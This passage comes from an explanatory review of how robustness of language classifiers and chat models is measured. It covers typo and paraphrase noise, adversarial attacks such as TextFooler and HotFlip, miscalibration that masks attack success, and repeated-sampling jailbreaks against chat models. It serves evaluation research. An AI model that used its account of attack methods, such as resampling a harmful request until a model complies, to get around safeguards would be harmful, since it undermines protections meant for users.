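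The benefit did not extend to Reddit posts, where training with random errors changed the score from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English and from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French. The posts contained relatively few misspellings but many new words, emoticons and abbreviations, such as "catho" for "catholique". Deleting letters at random does little to prepare a system for these, so robustness did not carry over even between two kinds of accidental variation.

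#### Retraining on Wikipedia edits

Wu and colleagues retrained six encoder models to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, adding more than 5,000 edited passages to each training set. They tested the models on questions that encoder models had got wrong after the passage was edited. The table gives the results for one version of SQuAD as F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer.

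| Model | Unchanged passages, before | Unchanged, after | Edited passages, before | Edited, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 70.5 | 63.4 | 47.6 | 51.9 |
| BERT-large | 83.7 | 80.1 | 70.2 | 67.5 |
| SpanBERT-large | 88.2 | 86.6 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.2 | 87.2 | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 89.6 | 90.9 | 78.8 | 81.1 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.5 | 91.8 | 78.5 | 81.5 |

Four of the six models improved on the edited passages, and five got worse on the unchanged ones. On SQuAD 2.0, all six improved on edited passages, by 1.5 to 4.5 points, and five lost up to 3.7 points on unchanged ones. Wu and colleagues measure robustness by the relative gap between the two scores. This measure can be misleading here, because BERT-large's gap narrowed slightly, from 16.1% to 15.8%, although the model got worse on both kinds of passage.

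Wu and colleagues' choice of questions may explain part of both the gains and the losses. If a model was right about the original passage and wrong about the edited one partly by luck, almost any retraining would tend to lower its score on the original passages and raise its score on the edited ones. Retraining the models on the original data with a different random seed would measure this effect.

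Wu and colleagues also retrained the models on text altered by 13 kinds of automatic change to characters and words. This helped with natural edits, sometimes more than training on natural edits did. The gains were largest for DistilBERT, the weakest model, and smaller for larger models.

### Small classifiers and attacks

Training on random changes protects classifiers unevenly against attacks. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiment, training on random character changes barely reduced HotFlip's success rate, but training on copies of reviews with words randomly replaced by synonyms helped noticeably against the one attack Jia and colleagues tried. The image classifier most robust to random noise had almost no protection against attack.

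Training on attacks has given mixed results even against the same attacks. *Is BERT Really Robust?* found that training BERT on TextFooler's output gave it some protection, but Morris and colleagues found no significant protection. They also trained BERT on 825 reviews from a version of TextFooler with stricter filters, and its robustness again did not change significantly. Training on the TextFooler reviews slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered text, while training on the smaller, cleaner set slightly raised it. The larger set probably contained more reviews whose original label no longer fitted. Neither experiment tested natural variation, so we don't know whether the training would help BERT classify ordinary reviewers' writing. But if training on an attack gives little protection against that attack, there is little protection to carry over to natural variation.

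Protection may not even extend from one attack to another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examines models that score texts, including reward models, which rate other models' answers. Training on HotFlip attacks made several kinds of word-swap attack harder but did not reliably help against attacks that insert extra content. Training on inserted content usually gave less protection against swaps, except in reward models.

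In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) distinguish robustness to natural noise from robustness to deliberate attacks and aim only at the second. Their method finds the direction in which a sentence's word vectors are strongest and removes it, without training on any altered text. It made small pre-trained models more robust to attacks, with about the same accuracy on unaltered text, but it could still leave a model just as sensitive to typos as before.

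### Language models trained for stability

Research on larger models has concentrated on making them less sensitive to how people phrase instructions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a thesis by Sadrieh (2026), starts from the idea that different wordings of the same example pull the model's parameters in different directions during training. For 57% of the parameters in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions, and averaging the gradients across wordings reduced their size by about a fifth.

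Sadrieh's remedy, Prompt-TIES, computes a separate gradient for each wording and discards the smallest entries. For each parameter, it then picks the sign, positive or negative, with the larger total magnitude and averages only the gradients that have that sign. After training on 48 datasets, Sadrieh tested the models on 11 others with several human-written prompts per example. In the two small models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, Prompt-TIES and a close variant roughly halved how much the score for the same example varied between prompts, but accuracy fell somewhat in the 1-billion-parameter model.

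The advantage disappeared in the two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained these through small add-on modules instead of updating all their parameters, and suspects that the modules are the reason. But these models also differed from the others in size, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

A simpler method, which penalises a model for answering differently when the wording changes, was even less dependable. It gave the best results for Llama 3.1 8B but left both Qwen models worse than training on a single wording did. Sadrieh concludes that the consistency models learned this way did not transfer to new tasks. Consistent answers can also be wrong. In a sample of six especially unstable questions, Prompt-TIES gave the same answer to every wording of four, but one of those four answers was wrong.

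Tests with human-written prompts can show whether a model has become more stable for ordinary users, but not whether it has become harder to attack. Training may have made the model less sensitive to the kinds of changes people make when they reword a prompt, but left it sensitive to other changes that an attacker could use. A researcher could test this by running the same attack on the models before and after stability training and comparing the success rates.

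#### Borrowing a method from attack training

In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) took a defence against attacks and adapted it to ordinary paraphrases. Their program leaves the text unchanged and searches for the largest displacement of the hidden states that barely changes the model's loss on the reference answer. It then trains the model to give that answer despite the displacement. They call this adversarial training, but the displacement is closer to a harmless paraphrase than to an attack, because by the first-order account, a large displacement that barely changes the loss must be nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

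They tested the method on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with Cao and colleagues' 100 requests, each in eleven wordings. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised the worst score among the eleven wordings by 0.5 to 4 percentage points. The smaller gains could easily be due to chance, because there were only 100 requests and any worst score is subject to random variation. A separate measurement on Llama 2 13B fits the first-order account better. Answer quality tended to drop more when the worst paraphrase was further from the original request in the model's hidden states, with a rank correlation of 0.36.

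### Measuring both on the same models

Differences in how models handle accidental changes suggest that robustness is not a single trait, so a model that copes well with such changes may not be hard to attack. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) reports that language models respond alike to random changes to words but differently to random changes to characters, depending on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into the pieces a model reads. In *FLUKE* (2025), valid rewordings exposed failures more often on average than corrupted spelling or capitalization did.

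In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models on 300 passages with tokens replaced at random positions. The replacements were either random tokens or tokens chosen with a version of the HotFlip attack to raise the model's loss. The smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 3.92 per token on the original text. Replacing up to 5% of the tokens raised this to 4.81 with random tokens and 5.38 with HotFlip's. Across all six models, HotFlip's tokens raised the loss by 0.53 to 0.65 more than random tokens at the same positions.

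Chan and colleagues do not report a correlation between the two kinds of robustness. With 5% of tokens changed, the six models rank in the same order under random replacement and under attack. This matching order is only weak evidence about robustness, because a model that predicts ordinary text well starts with a lower loss in both tests.

Subtracting each model family's average loss on unchanged text from its average loss on changed text gives a more useful comparison. When up to 30% of tokens were replaced at random, the loss rose by about 0.94 less for the GPT-2 models than for the Qwen models. When 30% of characters were mistyped, it rose by 0.52 less. GPT-2's advantage shrank to only 0.06 under HotFlip at 30%, where the replacements were chosen by a search rather than at random.

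This comparison is only suggestive. The two families split text into tokens differently, which makes their losses hard to compare, and replacing almost a third of the tokens destroys much of the meaning. All six models are also far smaller than current commercial models. A firmer conclusion would require many more models and changes that preserve the correct answer, with both error rates measured on the same questions.

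## Choosing and reporting a robustness measure

A tester who knows a model's average-case and worst-case error still has to decide which one matters for her purpose. A help desk, a public ranking of models and a filter for abusive posts call for different figures:

| Question | Measure | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| How often do ordinary users meet failures? | Average error over a sample of real inputs | Inputs in the proportions in which people send them |
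| Is a ranking of models stable? | Spread of scores, and agreement between rankings, across wordings | Several wordings and repeated runs |
| How reliable is the system for the people it serves worst? | Score of the worst-served group, or a low percentile across users | Enough inputs from each group or user |
| Can a motivated attacker succeed? | Worst-case error under a stated threat model (the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions) | A strong attack fitted to the model, or a proof that no allowed change works |

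*Robustness in Large Language Models* describes evaluation as fragmented and without unified metrics. But a single score would have to weight each of these questions, and the appropriate weights would differ between a help desk and an abuse filter.

### Averages, groups and wordings

An average error rate depends on how often each kind of input appears in the test sample. Suppose that 20% of the messages to a help desk contain a typo, and that its model fails on 5% of clean messages and 12% of misspelled ones. The model's average error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 12%, or 6.4%, but a test that puts a typo in every message would give 12%. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems*, therefore want average-case tests to use data that reflect real frequencies. A worst-case test only requires knowing which changes are possible.

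The average error rate can also be low when the rate for one group is high. If a program that marks essays makes errors on 24% of answers from the 5% of pupils who have dyslexia and on 4% of everyone else's, its average error rate is only 5%. Tan and colleagues discuss such programs for Singapore, where people speak several varieties of English and many speak another language at home. They say a program marking the content of a history answer should ignore unusual grammar and most misspellings, while one marking grammar should react to grammatical errors but still ignore misspellings. The same edit can therefore belong in the perturbation set for one test but not for another.

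The right way to summarize a model's scores across different wordings of an instruction depends on who chooses the wording. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested language models with well over a hundred wordings of the instruction for most tasks. They argue that a developer who builds one fixed instruction into a product needs to know the model's highest score, because the developer can search for the best wording, while someone who releases a general-purpose model should report the average. The difference can be large. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B scored 74% with its best instruction and 17% on average. The 74% is probably a little too high, because each wording was tested on only 100 examples and the highest of many scores is partly due to luck. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to test the chosen wording again on new examples.

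They also checked whether different wordings ranked the models in the same order, using Kendall's W, the measure of agreement from 0 to 1 that Cao and colleagues applied to wordings. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on fifteen harder ones. With so many wordings, random rankings would give a W close to zero, so the wordings agreed somewhat, but not enough to trust a ranking based on only one. In an extreme case, the model T0pp ranked first with one wording and ninth with another. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and scoring on the harder tasks accepted only exact matches, which may have exaggerated the differences.

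Rankings also change when the wordings stay the same. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the order of prompts changed with the random seed, especially in small tests, and that correlations between the rankings were still far from perfect with 200 examples. A tester who compares wordings only once may therefore pick one that would not rank first if the test were repeated.

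#### Estimating the low end

Running a whole benchmark with a hundred wordings is expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, present PromptEval, a program that tries only a small share of the combinations of wording and question and estimates the rest. In its simplest form, it gives each wording i a number θᵢ for how well it works and each question j a number βⱼ for its difficulty. The estimated probability of a correct answer is

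1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

A wording with θ = 1 thus has a 73% chance of success on a question with β = 0 and a 50% chance on one with β = 1. PromptEval fits θ and β to the observed answers and uses them to estimate the missing ones. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it accurately estimated how scores varied over 100 wordings, using as much computation as two ordinary runs.

Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median score as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert at writing prompts could achieve, and the 5th as the low end for users without such skill. The last interpretation is a guess about users, because the calculation weights every wording in the pool equally and nobody knows whether unskilled users write like the worst 5%. A percentile across real users would avoid this guess, but it would require many requests from each user.

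### Mistaking one measure for another

If an attack succeeds on 90% of texts, ordinary users may still rarely meet a failure, because the attack program searched for those failures and users don't. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a guide to evaluation, divides robustness tests into natural perturbations and designed attacks, but its list of natural perturbations includes PromptBench, which Zhu and colleagues built from attack programs, and AdvGLUE++, a benchmark of adversarial text. A reader who used the score drops on these tests to estimate the effect of ordinary mistakes would probably overestimate that effect.

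The opposite mistake is to treat a good result on random typos as evidence of security. Random tests easily miss rare failures that an attacker could find by searching, as in the earlier example of a model that fails on one version in a million.

A good worst-case result doesn't extend beyond its own perturbation set either. In 2018 the leading defence for classifiers of handwritten digits was designed for changes of up to 0.3 of each pixel's range, and nobody had broken it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit but changed only the background, which kept the digits readable, and the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. An even simpler attack, drawing a randomly placed line across the image, took a median of six attempts to cause an error.

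Testers can also mistake the failure of a weak attack for robustness. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that three papers had shown by 2018 to be less robust than their inventors had reported. Most of that work concerned images, but a weak attack can also make a text classifier look robust.

#### How extreme confidence hides errors

A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. It then turns the logits l into probabilities:

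p_c = exp(l_c / T) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ / T)

The temperature T is normally 1. Changing it makes the classifier more or less confident but never changes which class has the highest probability.

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a logit of 3 for "positive" and −1 for "negative". The gap of 4 corresponds to a 98.2% probability that the review is positive. If a synonym narrows the gap to 3, the probability falls to 95.3%, so TextFooler keeps the synonym and searches for another. Dividing the logits by T = 0.1 widens the gaps to 40 and 30, and both probabilities then round to exactly 1 in single precision. The synonym still brings the review just as close to the boundary, but TextFooler detects no change in probability and has nothing to guide its search. An attack that uses the gradient of the probability has the same problem, because that gradient is practically zero.

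In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on a film-review classifier built on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. The classifier got 89.0% of unaltered reviews right and 17.8% under attack by TextFooler. Lowering the temperature after training raised its accuracy under attack to 54.4%, although this did not change its answer to any possible text.

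An attacker who can read the logits can undo this. Raina and colleagues chose the temperature that best fit the classifier's probabilities to a set of labelled reviews, ran TextFooler on the rescaled classifier, and submitted the resulting texts to the original one. The original classifier's accuracy was again 17.8%. Making the classifier extremely unsure gave much less false protection, with 21.0% accuracy under TextFooler. Fitting the temperature to labelled reviews didn't remove that protection, but searching directly for the temperature at which attacks worked best removed it.

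Developers can make a model look more robust than it is without meaning to. One training method intended to make models robust produced a classifier that gave almost 100% confidence to nearly every answer. Its accuracy under the TextFooler attack appeared to be 56.5%, but was only 18.4% after its confidence scores were rescaled. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step that normalises the gradient during training, and adding this step to ordinary training had a similar effect. They also found that training at a very high temperature did improve robustness. Accuracy under TextFooler, measured after rescaling, rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one percentage point.

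They recommend rescaling the temperature in every robustness test. This is easy for a model's owner, who has the logits. An outsider who sees only rounded probabilities may be unable to do it, which makes the classifier harder for them to attack this way. But the classifier still makes the same errors, and attacks developed on another model can still expose some of them.

### Success rates that are too high

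Attack success rates can also make a model look less robust than it is. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) propose a stricter rate in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*. Like the usual rate, it covers only texts that the model originally handled correctly. An attack counts as successful only if the altered text makes the model err, has the same correct label as the original and gets past a detector, a second classifier trained to recognise altered texts.

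The tests covered five attacks and 19 models. When TextFooler attacked a version of GPT-2 that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, the usual success rate was 94.9% and the corrected rate was 6%. The 6% is approximate because each rate comes from at most 100 examples, and GPT-4, which checked whether the label still applied, had an estimated error of 10% to 20%.

The correction combines two changes. It removes texts whose correct label has changed, which fixes the measurement, but it also adds a detector, which changes the system under attack. For three of the five attacks, the original label was no longer correct for about 40% of the altered texts on average. If the same was true of TextFooler's attack on GPT-2, at least 94.9% − 40%, or about 55%, of the attacks fooled the model without changing the correct label. The detector would then account for more than half of the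 drop from 94.9% to 6%.

The detector also had an easy task, because Gupta and colleagues had trained it on TextFooler's output and the attacks did not take the detector into account. An attacker who could query both the detector and the model under attack would keep searching until a text fooled both. The 6% therefore applies to attackers who don't know about the detector or don't respond to it. The detector did catch many texts from attacks it had not trained on, but it often missed those from BAE, which uses a language model to suggest words.

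A detector that flags everything would reduce any attack's success to zero, so Gupta and colleagues also report how often theirs flags genuine texts. The rate was 6.6% for the sentence pairs and 0.8% for a news-sorting task. When attacks are rare, even a 6.6% rate can produce more false alarms than caught attacks. If 10 of 1,000 inputs are attacks, the detector raises about 65 false alarms and catches at most 10 attacks.

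#### Different numbers of attempts

Success rates from different tests are often not comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine attacks that try to make chat models comply with harmful requests. In one published comparison, a method that succeeded on 89% of requests seemed far better than another that succeeded on 31%. But the first method generated 392 answers to each request and submitted the one that looked most successful, while the second generated only one. A method with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

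Repeating an unaltered request can succeed almost as often as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests received at least one answer that counted as a success. The best of 17 published attacks had reached 88% on the same model, although a different program judged the answers. A fair test of an attack therefore has to compare it with repetition and give both the same number of attempts.

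The program that judges the answers can distort a comparison too. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

tα + f(1 − α)

Suppose two systems both have a true rate of 50%. If t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 for the first, its measured rate is 60%. If t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 for the second, its measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time for both, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Testers have to check the judge's two kinds of error separately for each system.

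### How common do attacks have to be?

A company may have to choose between a model that is more accurate on ordinary inputs and one that is harder to attack. In his paper with Gilmer and colleagues, Ian Goodfellow argues that it is usually unrealistic to assume that attackers are never present or always present. The choice should depend on how often the model will face attackers.

Suppose model A gets 95% of normal inputs right and 10% of attacks, while model B gets 88% and 60%. If a share a of all inputs are attacks, their overall accuracies in per cent are

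A: 95(1 − a) + 10a = 95 − 85a

B: 88(1 − a) + 60a = 88 − 28a

The two are equal when 57a = 7, so B is better overall only if more than 12.3% of inputs are attacks. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real comparison of image classifiers, in which a defended model beat an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Another defended model in that comparison was never the best choice, although it was more accurate than the first defended model on normal inputs and more robust than the undefended one. The same is true of a made-up model C that gets 90% right on normal inputs and 20% under attack. When 12.3% of inputs are attacks, A and B both get 84.6% right, and C gets 81.4%. A is better than C when attacks are less common than that, and B is better than C when they are more common.

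#### When the sum misleads

The calculation treats every error as equally bad. If a successful attack is c times as bad as an ordinary error, the break-even share becomes 7/(7 + 50c). With c = 20, B is the better choice once 0.7% of inputs are attacks. For a spam filter, c may be below 1. Gilmer and colleagues point out that losing an important email is worse than letting one spam message through. If losing the email is five times as bad, c is 0.2 and the break-even share rises to 41%.

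The share of inputs that are attacks may also depend on whether the company chooses A or B. Suppose 5% of inputs are attacks while the company uses B. At that share, A would be more accurate (90.8% versus 86.6%). But if the company switches to A and its weakness attracts more attacks, raising their share to 20%, A's accuracy falls to 78%.

The accuracies under attack also do not stay fixed. An attacker who only needs to get one abusive post through can write a new one after each rejection. With three independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.9% against A and 78.4% against B, so B's advantage falls from 50 percentage points on one attempt to 21.5 on three. B's 60% accuracy may also be the result of a weak attack. If B is merely overconfident, a rescaled attack could lower its accuracy to 10% as well, and then B would not be the better choice at any share of attacks.

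Accuracy figures for normal inputs need the same scrutiny. Model A may score 95% on a benchmark of clean, edited text, but the messages people send contain typos that affect model A more than model B. The calculation should use average-case accuracy on those messages.

### What to state with a result

A robustness score is hard to interpret without the following details:

- Where the changed inputs came from, and how often such changes occur in use. "Typos" could mean misspellings from last month's messages or random letters in half of the words.
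- Whether anyone selected inputs by looking at a model's errors and, if so, which model's.
- What the attacker could see, and how many queries and final attempts were allowed for each input.
- How many altered texts people checked, and in how many the original answer was still correct.
- How the scoring program or judge recognised a correct answer, and how often it was wrong for each model. Rigid matching can mark a right answer as wrong.
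- How often each model answered the same input, and how much the results varied.
- The results on unchanged inputs, on average and in the worst case, all in the same metric. The worst result also needs the number of versions tried, since it tends to get worse as that number grows.

Tan and colleagues suggest adding average and worst results to a system's model card, a short document that describes a model's training data, intended uses and limitations. They also recommend setting a maximum gap between the two results. Average error needs a limit too, because a model that fails on every input has no gap. Tan and colleagues call the score on the worst inputs found a lower bound on performance, but a search can miss inputs on which the system does even worse.

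Suppose a classifier correctly labels 930 of 1,000 unchanged film reviews, and 910 after each review receives one typo drawn from a record of real ones. TextFooler, with access to the classifier's scores and up to 500 queries per review, reduces the number correct to 620, a success on 310 reviews. People check 200 of these and find that the original label still applies to 180. If the same proportion holds for the rest, about 279 of the 310 successes are genuine. The average-case error for such typos is 9%. The worst-case error for TextFooler's substitutions is at least about 35%, counting the 70 original errors and the 279 genuine successes, and a stronger attack could raise this estimate.
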